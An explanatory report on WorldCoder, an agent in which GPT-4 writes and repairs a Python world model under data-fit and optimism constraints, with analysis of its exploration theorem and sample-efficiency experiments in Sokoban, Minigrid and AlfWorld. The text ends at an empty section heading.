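# WorldCoder: an AI agent that learns how its world works by writing a Python program

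## How WorldCoder learns a program that predicts its world

WorldCoder is an AI agent that learns how an unfamiliar environment works by writing a Python program that predicts it. A large language model (an AI system that writes text and code) drafts the program and repairs it when its predictions are wrong. A separate search algorithm runs the program to choose what the agent does next. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), all then at Cornell University, introduced the system in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. They posted a first version in February 2024 and published the paper later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

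Ellis came to the project from program synthesis, the problem of finding a program that satisfies a specification. His earlier system, described in *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), learns to solve problems by writing programs. Other researchers had already used programs as models of an environment, but mostly in small languages that they designed for the purpose. The Apperception Engine, from *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), explains a sequence of observations with a symbolic theory of persisting objects and general laws. EMPA, from *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), writes its models for a game-engine simulator and learns new Atari-style games within minutes of play. In *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (2023), Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues designed a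 language called Autumn for grid worlds, and their algorithm recovered 27 of 30 test programs from recordings of play. A restricted language keeps the search manageable because there are fewer programs to consider, but it can express only what its designers thought of. Tang and colleagues wanted to use a general-purpose language, and by 2024 language models could write Python well enough to make that practical.

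### States, actions, rewards and models

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which describes how things currently stand, and picks an *action*. The environment answers with a new state and a *reward*, which is just a number. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, and in WorldCoder's setting it ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent tries to maximize

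$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps into the future and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less.

A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Before acting, the agent can run a sequence such as "right, right, up" through the model, see where it leads, and compare it with the alternatives. This search for a good sequence of actions is called *planning*, and the algorithm that does it is the *planner*.

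In WorldCoder, the language model writes a Python program that simulates the world. As Tang and colleagues put it, the language model "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world". They reject the more obvious design, in which the language model is itself the world model and predicts what happens from a description of the situation. They don't rely on it for planning either, a task at which the models of 2023 did badly. They use it for its rough idea of how worlds like this one tend to work and its ability to write and debug code.

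The WorldCoder paper compares this approach with two kinds of agent. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to act by trial, error and reward. It starts with very little prior knowledge, so it has to learn even that walls are solid, and it needs a great deal of experience to learn. A ReAct agent calls a language model at every step to reason in words and then name an action. It has plenty of prior knowledge, but its assumptions about the environment are stored in the model's weights, which don't change as it plays. Each call to the model also costs money.

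| | Prior knowledge | Experience needed to learn a world model | Language-model calls per new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep RL with a learned world model | Low | High | None |
| ReAct-style agent | High | None, since it never updates one | Grows with the length of the task |
| WorldCoder | High | Low | At most one, once the program is right |

WorldCoder's single call writes a reward function for the new goal. The figure of one call is an average over many tasks in one environment, and it excludes the calls WorldCoder made to learn the program.

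### Objects and functions

Tang and colleagues tested the agent in three environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player on a grid pushes boxes onto target squares. Minigrid is a suite of small grid games with keys, doors, balls and boxes. Each task in it comes with an instruction such as "open the door". AlfWorld is a simulated household in which a robot does chores like putting a hot egg in the fridge.

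In all of these environments, WorldCoder receives a *symbolic state*, a list of named objects with attributes, rather than pixels. In the grid games, every object has a name and whole-number coordinates, and some have other attributes. For example, a Minigrid state might contain a yellow key at (1, 3), a yellow door at (2, 2) whose state is "locked", and an agent at (1, 2) that faces a certain direction and carries nothing.

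The program has two parts. The *transition function* $\hat{T}$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The *reward function* $\hat{R}$ takes a step and a goal written in plain English, and returns the reward and whether the episode is over. (The hats mark these as the agent's guesses at the true $T$ and $R$.) Only the reward function depends on the goal, so the agent can keep its transition function when the goal changes. For example, a locked door blocks the way whether the instruction is to open it or to fetch a ball.

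To count as a correct model, the program has to reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. WorldCoder keeps a *replay buffer* $D$, a record of every step, and each entry holds the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$, the next state $s'$, the goal $c$ and the end-of-episode flag $d$. The *data-fit constraint*, which the paper calls $\phi_1$, is

$$\forall (s,a,r,s',c,d)\in D:\quad \hat{T}(s,a)=s' \;\wedge\; \hat{R}(c)(s,a,s')=(r,d).$$

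For every recorded step, the transition function must return exactly the state that followed, and the reward function must return exactly the reward and flag that came with it. In one example from the paper's prompts, a draft reward function returned −0.1 for a Minigrid action that changed nothing, but the game had given a reward of 0.0. This single mismatch was enough for the draft to be sent back for repair.

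The constraint $\phi_1$ is strict, but it doesn't favor general rules over a list of recorded steps. A program that looked up each answer in such a list would satisfy it perfectly but would be useless in any situation that hadn't been recorded. The generality has to come from the language model, which tends to write code the way people do, with a rule for walls and a rule for doors. The repair prompts also encourage this slightly by asking the model to shorten the code if it gets too long.

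### The loop

WorldCoder begins with an empty buffer and no program, and it acts at random until it has something to learn from. From then on it runs a simple cycle:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent reads the goal and stores the initial state.
2. Before each action, it checks the current program against the data-fit constraint. It also checks the *optimism constraint*, which requires that, according to the program, some sequence of actions reaches the goal with positive reward.
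3. If either check fails, and the buffer holds at least 10 actions, the language model writes or repairs the program.
4. With probability 5% the agent takes a random action. Otherwise the planner runs the program and picks one.
5. The environment responds, the agent adds the step to the buffer, and the cycle returns to the check.

WorldCoder uses the language model only at the third step, when something is wrong. Checking the program against the buffer only requires running Python.

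For the grid games the planner is *value iteration* with a limited depth, a textbook method that works out how good each state is by looking one step further ahead each time. Because the program gives a single next state for every action, the calculation is short:

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\big[\,r+\gamma V_{k-1}(s')\,\big],\qquad s'=\hat{T}(s,a),$$

where $V_k(s)$ is the best total reward that the agent can collect from $s$ within $k$ steps, $r$ comes from the reward function, $V_0$ is zero, and the second term drops out if the step ends the episode. The agent takes the action that achieves the maximum.

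Household chores take too many steps for this, so in AlfWorld Tang and colleagues switched to *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. The usual version judges a branch by playing it out to the end. They dropped the play-outs, reasoning that these waste computation in a world with no randomness and no reward before the end. Their version scores a branch by how many words its description shares with the goal. If the goal mentions an alarm clock and a desk, a branch in which the robot picks up the alarm clock scores higher than one in which it heats an apple.

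### Writing and repairing the program

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4, with a limit of 50 requests for each synthesis problem. The first prompt contains seven steps drawn at random from the buffer, each with a short description of what changed, and a code template to fill in. For Minigrid, the template already defines classes for keys, doors, walls, boxes, balls and lava, along with helper functions that look up objects by name or position. GPT-4 therefore starts with the types of object and has to work out how they behave.

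The first draft is usually wrong somewhere, so Tang and colleagues use *refinement*, in which they show GPT-4 its own program, a few steps that the program predicts correctly, and a *counterexample*, a step that it predicts wrongly. The prompt also includes the wrong prediction, or the error message if the code crashed. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 had left out the code for turning left and written only a comment about "existing code" and an instruction to do nothing. The program therefore predicted that a left turn changes nothing, but in the recorded step the agent had turned to face another way.

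Complex programs need several rounds of refinement, and each round produces another program that could be refined next. It isn't clear which one to pick, since even the program with the best record so far may be a dead end, with an early mistake that every repair works around. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study which concluded that, for a fixed budget, it is better to keep generating new programs from scratch than to refine existing ones.

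Their answer is an algorithm called REx (for "refine, explore, exploit"), which Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, worked out in a separate NeurIPS 2024 paper. REx treats each program like a slot machine with unknown odds, where pulling the lever means requesting a repair and winning means getting a perfect program. For each program it draws a random number $\theta$ from a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability:

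$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(1+Ch,\;\; 1+C(1-h)+N\big).$$

Here $h$ is the program's score (the share of recorded steps it gets right), $N$ is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and $C$ sets how much the score matters. REx then repairs the program with the highest drawn number.

WorldCoder's first version used $C=5$. With that setting, the draws for a new program that gets 60% of the steps right come from Beta(4, 3) and average 4/7, or about 0.57. A new program at 40% averages 3/7, or about 0.43, so WorldCoder will usually pick the better one first. After three failed repairs, the better program's average drops to 4/10, and the weaker one becomes the more likely pick. Every program keeps some chance of a high draw, so none is ruled out.

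REx mainly reduces the number of calls that refinement needs. On competition programming, visual puzzles and a software-verification task, it typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer calls than the alternatives, though it brought no speedup on the easiest programming problems. It usually solved only modestly more problems in the end. Saving calls matters a lot for WorldCoder, which is capped at 50 requests. The agent runs REx first until the program fits the data and then again until it also satisfies the optimism constraint. If it runs out of requests, it keeps the best program so far, so the planner sometimes has to work with a model that conflicts with data the agent has already recorded.

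### One push in Sokoban

The paper prints the transition function that WorldCoder learned for Sokoban, which is short enough to follow by hand. The function begins with a table that turns each action into a change of coordinates, so "move right" is (1, 0) and "move up" is (0, −1). Suppose the player is at (2, 3), a box is at (3, 3), the square at (4, 3) is free, and the action is "move right".

The function adds the change to the player's position and gets (3, 3). It checks for a wall there and finds none. It then checks for a box there and finds one, so it adds the same change to the box's position and gets (4, 3). The most important line then checks whether any box or wall is at (4, 3). There is none, so the function moves the box to (4, 3) and the player to (3, 3).

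If there is a wall at (4, 3), the function runs as before until that last search, which now finds the wall. It then leaves the player and box where they were.

An earlier draft without this search would predict every free push correctly, and it would fully satisfy the data-fit constraint as long as the agent had only pushed boxes across open floor. When the agent pushes a box against a wall, the draft predicts a box inside the wall and a player at (3, 3), but the game returns an unchanged board. That step goes into the buffer, the draft fails the check before the next action, and GPT-4 receives the draft together with the blocked push and the wrong prediction. GPT-4 would probably repair the draft by adding one condition. If that condition covers only walls, the first attempt to push one box into another produces another counterexample.

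The function applies one rule to whichever direction the player is moving, so a single example of a blocked push to the right is enough to get blocked pushes correct in all four directions and anywhere on the board. A neural network trained from scratch would not necessarily generalize this way.

### Assumptions about the world

WorldCoder assumes that the environment is *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The data-fit constraint requires this. If a box occasionally slipped, the buffer would eventually hold two different outcomes for the same state and action, and no function can return both. The agent would then keep requesting repairs that could not succeed.

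WorldCoder also assumes that the state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. In a game described by Das and colleagues, the player can shoot only after collecting a coin, but the screen never shows the number of coins, so the same click on the same picture sometimes fires a bullet and sometimes doesn't. Their algorithm handles this by adding a hidden variable. WorldCoder's transition function takes only the current state and the action as input, so it can't keep track of such a count.

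Finally, someone has to supply the list of objects. Tang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They suggest using programs with probabilities in them to handle chance and pretrained object detectors to supply symbols, and they point out that high-level task planning for robots usually makes similar assumptions. That seems a fair argument that the problem is worth studying, though in robotics getting from a camera image to a clean list of objects is a large part of the difficulty.

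At about the same time, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues at Aalto University also had a language model write a Python world model and correct it against recorded steps (*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, 2024). They too assumed a deterministic and fully observed environment. Their term "code world models" caught on, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, lists code as one of three main ways to construct a world model for language agents. They tested a wider range of environments than WorldCoder did, 18 in all, including physics simulations with continuous quantities. In their tests, their search method wrote programs at least as good as those from WorldCoder's original algorithm.

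That comparison concerns only writing code, though, because Dainese and colleagues collected the data beforehand. For most environments they supplied a written description, five runs of random play and five by a mediocre player who had at least passed some score. Their language model therefore had examples of fairly successful play from the start. WorldCoder has to find its own examples, and ten random actions in a Minigrid room with a locked door will almost never earn a reward.

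## Optimism as a rule for exploring

If an agent has never earned a reward, every reward in its buffer is zero, so a reward function that always returns zero fits the data perfectly. Many transition functions fit the data too. In one example from the paper's prompts, GPT-4's draft for a room with a locked door handles left and right turns and leaves the world unchanged for every other action. A program like this can satisfy the data-fit constraint, but it is useless for planning because no sequence of actions in it leads to a reward.

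Taking random actions is a slow way to find a reward. Minigrid has seven actions, so if exactly one sequence of ten actions earned the reward, a random attempt would find it about once in 282 million tries. Real tasks usually have many successful sequences, but the odds still shrink quickly as the shortest one gets longer.

### Requiring a route to the goal

WorldCoder's answer is the optimism constraint, which the paper calls $\phi_2$. For an episode that starts in state $s_0$ with goal $c$, it requires

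$$\exists\, a_1,s_1,\dots,a_\ell,s_\ell:\quad \hat{T}(s_{i-1},a_i)=s_i \text{ for every } i,\;\text{ and }\; \hat{R}(c)(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,1)\text{ with } r>0.$$

In words, some list of actions must end the episode with a positive reward when the program runs it from the starting state. (The 1 is the end-of-episode flag.) Such a list must exist for every starting state and goal that the agent has stored. If several programs fit the data, the agent should act on one in which it can succeed.

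Optimism about the unknown is an old principle in reinforcement learning, but it usually takes the form of a bonus for uncertain actions. WorldCoder's own planner for AlfWorld uses one when it decides which branch of imagined futures to look at next. It scores a branch $v'$ below a point $v$ as

$$\frac{Q(v')}{N(v')}+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(v)}{N(v')}},$$

where the first term is the branch's average score so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With $c=1$ and 100 visits to $v$, a branch with 4 visits gets a bonus of about 1.5 and a branch with 50 visits gets about 0.4.

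The optimism constraint is a yes-or-no test of a whole program, and one successful route is enough to pass. It uses no visit counts or exploration bonus, so the agent doesn't try rare actions for their own sake. If the current program contains a route to the goal, the agent follows it and may never explore the rest of the world.

Neural world models can also be made optimistic. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a term to the usual training objective that slightly shifts the model's predicted transitions toward higher rewards. This improved two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, on many standard benchmarks, with especially large gains in some games where reward is rare. In that method, optimism is balanced against the rest of the training objective, whereas a WorldCoder program must both fit every recorded step and predict a route to reward.

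### Inventing a reward

A reward function that always returns zero can never satisfy the optimism constraint, so before its first success, the agent has to invent a reward that it hasn't earned yet but could earn according to its program. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a door with a key it has never found. GPT-4 might write a reward for touching the key. If the agent touches it and gets no reward, that step enters the buffer, the invented reward no longer fits the data, and GPT-4 has to invent another. But the agent now knows how to reach the key, which it must do to open the door.

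A reward for standing in some unvisited corner would satisfy the constraint just as well as one involving the key. GPT-4 makes the sensible choice because it can read the goal and has some knowledge of what keys are for. The repair prompt also steers it toward that choice. The prompt contains the program, the goal, the starting state and the list of valid actions, along with questions about why the goal is out of reach, what subgoals the agent needs to achieve first, and what is missing from the code.

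### A run in UnlockPickup

The paper's appendix follows one run in UnlockPickup, a Minigrid task in which the agent must fetch a box from behind a locked door. The agent's first random actions only turned it, so the first transition function, based entirely on observation, covered only turns. The first reward function was a guess based on the wording of the goal. It gave a reward of 1 for moving closer to the box and 100 for picking it up, and it fitted the data only because the agent hadn't moved yet.

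An agent that can only turn can't fetch a box, so the program failed the optimism check. GPT-4 then guessed a rule for moving forward, which the agent had never managed to do. Under this rule, the agent moves one square in the direction it faces unless a wall is there. GPT-4 also rewrote the reward function to give a reward of 1 and end the episode when the agent holds the green box, which happened to be right. The agent then tested one guess after another by carrying out its plans.

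| What GPT-4 guessed | What the agent tried | What it observed |
|---|---|---|
| Only walls block movement | Walking through the locked door | The door blocked it |
| The agent picks up objects from its own square | Stepping onto the key | The key blocked it |
| The agent can pick up an object in front of it, and a matching key changes the door to "unlocked" | Taking the key and using it on the door | The pickup worked, but the door became "open" |
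| The agent can hold two objects | Picking up the box while holding the key | The pickup failed |

After the last failure, GPT-4 added a rule that the agent needs empty hands to pick something up. It also corrected its earlier guess about dropping, so that a dropped object lands on the free square in front of the agent. The agent succeeded with that program. Tang and colleagues report that it needed no more than 100 actions, and that WorldCoder failed at this task without the optimism constraint.

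GPT-4 correctly guessed some of the most useful rules, including those for the reward and for picking up an object from the next square, before the agent had any evidence for them. Minigrid's code has been public since 2018, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data. But GPT-4 can't simply have been reproducing memorized rules, because it got several of them wrong first.

The final program, which Tang and colleagues call correct, is good enough to win but still contains an error. If the agent tried to open a door with empty hands, the code would look up the color of an object that doesn't exist and crash. The optimism constraint gives the agent no reason to find this error, because the agent's route to the goal never triggers it.

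### Scoring a program that is partly right

REx, the algorithm that picks which program to repair next, needs a score for programs that meet only some of these requirements. The full score is

$$h=\frac{n_{\text{fit}}+\mathbf{1}[\phi_1]\cdot n_{\text{goal}}}{|D|+|D_{sc}|},$$

where $n_{\text{fit}}$ is the number of recorded steps that the program explains, $n_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of starting conditions from which it offers a route to the goal, and $|D|$ and $|D_{sc}|$ are the total numbers of steps and starting conditions. The factor $\mathbf{1}[\phi_1]$ is 1 if the program explains every step and 0 otherwise, so routes count for nothing until the fit is perfect.

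Suppose the agent has recorded 20 steps and 2 starting conditions. A program that explains 18 steps scores 18/22, or about 0.82, even if both goals are reachable in it. A program that explains all 20 steps, but in which only one goal is reachable, scores 21/22, or about 0.95, and still fails because passing requires 22/22.

This ordering stops GPT-4 from gaining points by inventing a world that is easy to win but contradicts the record. It also makes optimism count for less as the buffer grows. With 500 steps and 2 starting conditions, a program that fits every step but reaches neither goal scores 500/502. REx then chooses which program to repair almost entirely by how often it has already tried to repair each one.

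### The theorem

Tang and colleagues back the constraint with a theorem. If the agent plans perfectly with a program that satisfies both constraints, and the true rules are among the programs it considers, then the number of actions it needs to reach the goal is at most

$$\text{diameter}\times(\text{logical dimensionality}+1).$$

The *diameter* of the real environment is the largest number of steps the agent could need to get from one state to another by the shortest route. In a corridor of ten squares where the agent moves one square at a time, the diameter is 9.

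The *logical dimensionality* of a set of candidate programs is the size of the largest mutually independent set of observations. A set of observations is *mutually independent* if, for each observation in it, some candidate explains all the others but not that one. For example, if there are three levers, and each either works or does nothing, there are eight candidate programs. Three observations, one for each lever, are enough to identify the correct program. None of them follows from the other two, so the logical dimensionality is 3.

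The proof relies on every plan either reaching the goal or producing a counterexample. The program predicts that the plan will reach the goal, so the agent succeeds if every prediction is right. A wrong prediction is a counterexample, which gives the agent new information because the program had explained everything up to then. The proof shows that the agent needs at most one diameter's worth of actions to find each counterexample, and that it can find at most as many counterexamples as the logical dimensionality. After the last counterexample, the next plan succeeds. Random exploration, by comparison, can need exponentially many actions in the worst case.

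### What the theorem assumes

WorldCoder's planners search to a limited depth or for a limited time, and Tang and colleagues blame planning for the agent's failure on Sokoban levels with five or more boxes. A good program can also fail the optimism check because a weak planner missed a route that exists.

The synthesizer can also use up its GPT-4 requests, and the agent may then have to act on a program that already contradicts the buffer. If a plan fails in that case, it may only repeat a mistake already recorded there.

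Python can express the rules of any of these games, so it seems safe to assume that the true rules are among the candidates. It can also express a lookup table with an arbitrary result for every action in every state. If all such tables are candidates, every combination of state and action is a separate fact to learn. With 1,000 states and seven actions, the logical dimensionality is at least 7,000, and the guarantee is hardly better than trying every action in every state. Tang and colleagues expect the figure to be much smaller in practice, which is plausible because GPT-4 rarely writes lookup tables. The theorem doesn't account for the kinds of programs GPT-4 tends to write, though they probably explain the agent's speed in UnlockPickup more than anything in the proof does.

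Irreversible moves are a separate problem because they can make the diameter infinite, in which case the bound sets no limit. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the agent can't return to the starting state. Starting a new episode would return it to the start, but the theorem doesn't assume resets.

### Where the bound fails

The bound also seems to fail when all its assumptions hold. The two examples below are original to this report.

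In a world of 100 cells in a row, the agent can step left or right, and it also has actions that jump straight to any cell. There are two candidate programs: the true one, and one in which the jumps do nothing. The diameter is 1, because a single jump connects any two cells. The logical dimensionality can't exceed the number of candidates, which is 2, so the bound is at most 1 × (2 + 1) = 3 actions. If the agent starts at one end with the no-jump program and the goal is at the other end, the program satisfies both constraints, because it fits the data and predicts a route to the goal. The agent may then walk all 99 steps to the goal without finding a counterexample.

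The mistake is the claim that a plan takes no more actions than the diameter. The diameter measures routes in the real world, but the planner searches for routes in the program. If the program wrongly predicts that shortcuts will fail, the planner's routes can be much longer.

The count of counterexamples also has a gap. Suppose a safe opens for every number from some threshold up to 100, and each threshold from 1 to 100 has its own candidate program. If the true threshold is 100, an agent that starts with the most generous program, threshold 1, may try 1, then 2, then 3, and fail 99 times before it succeeds. Each failure gives new information, since knowing that 1 to 49 fail doesn't show whether 50 does. But once 50 has failed, the earlier failures all follow from it, so no two failures are mutually independent. The logical dimensionality is 2 and the diameter is 1, which again gives a bound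 of 3 actions, although the agent needs 100.

The proof shows only that a new counterexample doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The theorem also requires that none of the earlier ones follows from the rest. A different measure, the *eluder dimension*, fits the argument better. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021), following Russo and Van Roy, defines it as the length of the longest sequence in which each point is independent of the points before it. On the safe, such a sequence can include all 99 wrong numbers.

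*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) had already used this measure for an optimistic learner in worlds without randomness. Wen and Van Roy proved that the learner acts optimally in all but a limited number of episodes, with the limit set by the eluder dimension. Counting episodes also avoids the problem with the row of cells, since a slow episode counts once however many steps it takes.

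A weaker bound on actions still holds for WorldCoder. Suppose there are $N$ candidate programs, no plan is longer than $L$ steps, and there is always a route from the agent's current position under its current program. The last condition is an extra assumption, because the optimism constraint guarantees a route only from the start of an episode. Every counterexample rules out at least the program in use and never rules out the true one, so there can be at most $N-1$ counterexamples, and the agent needs at most $L\times N$ actions. This bound is exactly 100 for the safe. For the row of cells it is 198, though the agent actually takes 99 steps.

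This guarantee is much weaker, since $N$ can be enormous. It's still true that each plan either succeeds or gives the agent something to learn from, and the UnlockPickup run fits this pattern. GPT-4's mistakes there mostly made the task look easier than it was, for example by having a door that doesn't block the way, and such mistakes lead to short plans that fail early.

### Removing the constraint

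Tang and colleagues also ran the agent without the optimism constraint and found that the constraint mattered more when rewards were rarer. It made little difference in Sokoban, where random play finds rewards quickly because the game gives a reward of 1 for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for solving the level. In Minigrid, the agent could solve the harder tasks from scratch only with the constraint. An agent that had already learned from easier tasks relied on the constraint less for exploring but still needed it to follow new instructions. In AlfWorld, the agent got no reward on any task without the constraint, but typically completed the task in its first episode with it, after around 20 exploratory steps.

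The experiments used only three random seeds, but the difference between some reward and none is unlikely to be due to luck. However, the paper compares optimism only with random exploration, not with another directed method, such as a bonus for reaching states the agent hasn't visited. The results therefore show that the agent needs some direction, but leave open whether optimism is the best way to provide it.

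### Separating the rules from the goal

A later system keeps the optimism but applies it differently. In *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya, Ellis and colleagues, August 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes Python models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games in which the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal. Twin blocks every scored action until the program reproduces the entire record, but it doesn't require the program to offer a route to the goal. If the planner finds no route, the system looks for a goal to test and doesn't change the rules.

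Skoutnev and colleagues justify this split by noting that every action gives evidence about the rules, but only a completed level gives evidence about the goal. Their runs produced 11,557 examples for the rules and 179 for the goals, or about 65 to 1. The split also makes failures easier to interpret. In WorldCoder, when the program has no route to the goal, GPT-4 may change the physics, the reward or both, as it did when it imagined forward movement. In one of Twin's games, the model wrote in its notes the opposite policy, that an action has no effect in the program until the agent has observed one.

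To find a goal, Twin searches the program for reachable states that look like progress, for example because a color has disappeared or a new one has appeared. The model writes a tentative goal that describes the most promising state. This goal must be false for every recorded frame, since none of those frames ended a level. The agent then takes the shortest route to that state. If the level ends, this confirms the goal. If the agent arrives and the level doesn't end, Twin discards that candidate for good. If a prediction fails on the way, Twin repairs the rules and keeps the goal for another attempt. When Twin has no candidate to test, the agent tries an unfamiliar action to see what it does.

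Twin cleared 179 of 183 levels, and its first guess at the goal was right on 156 of those 179. Goals were still its weak point. Its program predicted a win before 646 actions, and only 138 of those predictions came true. In one game it never finished, the program predicted the next frame correctly 92% of the time, but the agent spent 928 actions on the last level without finding out how to win. A program could also fit the record and still have poor rules. On actions the agent had never tried in the states it visited, the final programs predicted 70% of frames exactly overall, but only 10% in the worst game.

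None of this tests whether treating rules and goals differently helps. When Skoutnev and colleagues removed Twin's world model, planner and checks all at once, the average score fell from 93.3 to 61.1 out of 100. They didn't run a version with both of WorldCoder's constraints on the same games. Their argument from the imbalance of evidence is a good reason to treat rules and goals differently, but we don't know how much of Twin's score comes from doing so.

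## What the experiments show about sample efficiency and transfer

An agent is *sample-efficient* if it needs few actions in an environment to learn a task. In their 2024 experiments, Tang and colleagues found that WorldCoder needed far fewer actions than deep RL in Sokoban and Minigrid. The difference is hard to interpret because GPT-4 had prior knowledge that the deep RL networks lacked, and the agents didn't all receive the same information.

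### Sokoban

Given only the instruction "win the game", WorldCoder built its model of Sokoban over its first 50 actions. The model then worked on levels with more boxes, until the levels became too large for the planner, because the rule for pushing a box doesn't depend on the number of boxes.

Tang and colleagues trained two deep RL agents on the same game. PPO (proximal policy optimization) has no world model and adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to reward more likely. DreamerV3 learns a neural world model and trains inside it. Both needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes, roughly 20,000 times as many as WorldCoder took.

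PPO needed so many steps partly because of its settings. The agent played 256 copies of the game at once and, by the software's default, collected 2,048 steps from each copy before updating its network. It therefore couldn't learn anything until it had taken 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 steps, however easy the game was. Smaller batches would probably have reduced the total. But DreamerV3 played only one copy and also needed over a million steps, so better settings seem unlikely to close a gap this large.

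The third comparison was with a ReAct agent, which had the same pretrained knowledge of Sokoban as WorldCoder but solved only 15% ± 8% of basic levels. Tang and colleagues conclude that knowing about Sokoban isn't enough to play it well. That's right, but the ReAct agent may have known the rules perfectly and failed at planning, so we can't infer from its score how much WorldCoder learned from its 50 actions. A more direct test would be to have GPT-4 write the Sokoban program without seeing any recorded steps, then give that program to the planner.

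WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to learn the game, which cost about $15 at the time. It could then keep playing without calling GPT-4 again. If a ReAct agent used 2,000 tokens per action, a figure chosen for illustration, it would reach the same total after 200 actions. Learning a program therefore makes sense for an agent that will play many levels, but not for one that will play a single short level.

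### Minigrid and AlfWorld

In Minigrid, PPO needed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps to learn a workable but imperfect policy on most tasks. It never solved UnlockPickup, even after 300 million steps, whereas WorldCoder needed at most 100 actions.

UnlockPickup mainly tests exploration. Tang and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a lack of reward, since the agent almost never reached the box by chance and so had almost nothing to learn from. Standard PPO has nothing like WorldCoder's optimism constraint to direct its exploration, so a deep RL agent with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states would have been a stronger baseline.

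AlfWorld, the simulated household, tests whether the method can handle a larger set of rules. WorldCoder wrote a program of more than 250 lines, though its first success usually came after only about 20 exploratory steps. The program printed in the paper still has gaps and errors. When the robot heats something, the program calls a function whose body is empty, so it can't predict the result. It also wrongly predicts that nothing happens when the robot puts an object down, because picking the object up erases its recorded location, and the rule for putting it down applies only if that location matches the robot's.

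The AlfWorld planner also had help that the Minigrid planner didn't. Its score for matching an imagined future to the goal uses a formula from web search called BM25. Each word in the goal contributes more if it is rare among the futures examined so far. It also contributes more if it appears often in this one, but with diminishing returns. For a word that appears $n$ times in a future of average length, Tang and colleagues' settings give

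$$\frac{2.5\,n}{n+1.5}.$$

The planner's heuristic counts one mention of "alarmclock" as 1, two as about 1.43, and ten as only about 2.17. In a version where ten mentions counted ten times as much as one, the planner got stuck on long plans that kept picking up the alarm clock and going to the desk. The heuristic suits AlfWorld because AlfWorld's goals name the objects and furniture involved. It would help little with a goal such as "make breakfast". The AlfWorld result therefore reflects both the learned world model and a search method adapted to these tasks.

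### What counts as a sample

The number of environment steps doesn't account for what GPT-4 learned during pretraining. Sokoban dates from 1982, and Tang and colleagues say that GPT-4's training data probably includes descriptions of how to play it. They consider this "almost surely" an important reason the agent learns the game so quickly.

The agents' inputs differed too. In Minigrid, PPO received the same symbolic state as WorldCoder, so its slowness can't come from interpreting images. In Sokoban, PPO received a 7-by-7 image with one colored pixel for each square, which shows where everything is, but the network had to learn what each color means. PPO also chose among nine actions, while WorldCoder's learned program handles four. For DreamerV3, the paper gives the software and settings but doesn't describe the input.

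Even when both receive the same state, WorldCoder can use more of it than a network with random weights, because GPT-4 knows what words like "key", "locked" and "pick up" mean. The prompts also describe what changed at each step, so that GPT-4 doesn't have to compare two printed grids. These descriptions add no information about the world, since the agent could work them out from the two states. The code template supplies helper functions and ready-made object classes. The classes do add information, because they name balls, boxes and lava before the agent has encountered any of them.

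These results don't show that GPT-4 could have written a correct model without any observations. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and later model, wrote programs for Minigrid's dynamics that were right on 57.1% of test cases in DoorKey, a task with a locked door on the way to the goal, and 62.9% in UnlockPickup. Some programs turned the agent the wrong way because the vertical coordinate increases downward in that version of the game. A second step, in which the language model chose the most plausible of the competing predictions, raised the scores to 68.8% and 67.6%. Mistakes like a reversed turn are easy to correct once an agent has turned left and seen the result. WorldCoder probably gets much of its speed from starting with a nearly correct idea and using a few observations to fix the details.

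Giving the agent even more knowledge reduces the step count further. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, let a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra read an environment's source code and write a program that chooses actions directly. In DoorKey it reached the target of 80% success in 1,789 steps. DreamerV3 took 400,000, and a second deep RL method had not reached the target after 10 million. The 1,789 steps include a 100-episode test of the finished program, which probably accounts for most of them, since the total comes to fewer than 18 steps per test episode. On BabyAI, a related set of instruction-following tasks, the agent succeeded every time without taking any steps or seeing any demonstrations while it wrote the program.

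A step count measures how much an agent still has to find out when it starts. An agent given a game's source code could read the rules, so it would be odd to call it a faster learner than DreamerV3. WorldCoder falls between these two agents because it doesn't get the source code but can draw on a good deal of information about similar games from GPT-4's training.

The ranking can also change when researchers count tokens instead of steps. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, define sample efficiency by the number of tokens an agent uses. They ran WorldCoder with GPT-4o and a breadth-first planner on easy levels of three games, including Sokoban. Every agent they tested solved the levels, and asking a language model for the whole plan at once used the fewest tokens. WorldCoder used more because it had to write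 a program first. These levels differ from the ones used in 2024, so the results don't overturn the ReAct agent's 15% score. But they suggest that the score reflects the models of its time, and that a language model can now often solve an easy level without a separate planner.

### Sokoban with teleporters

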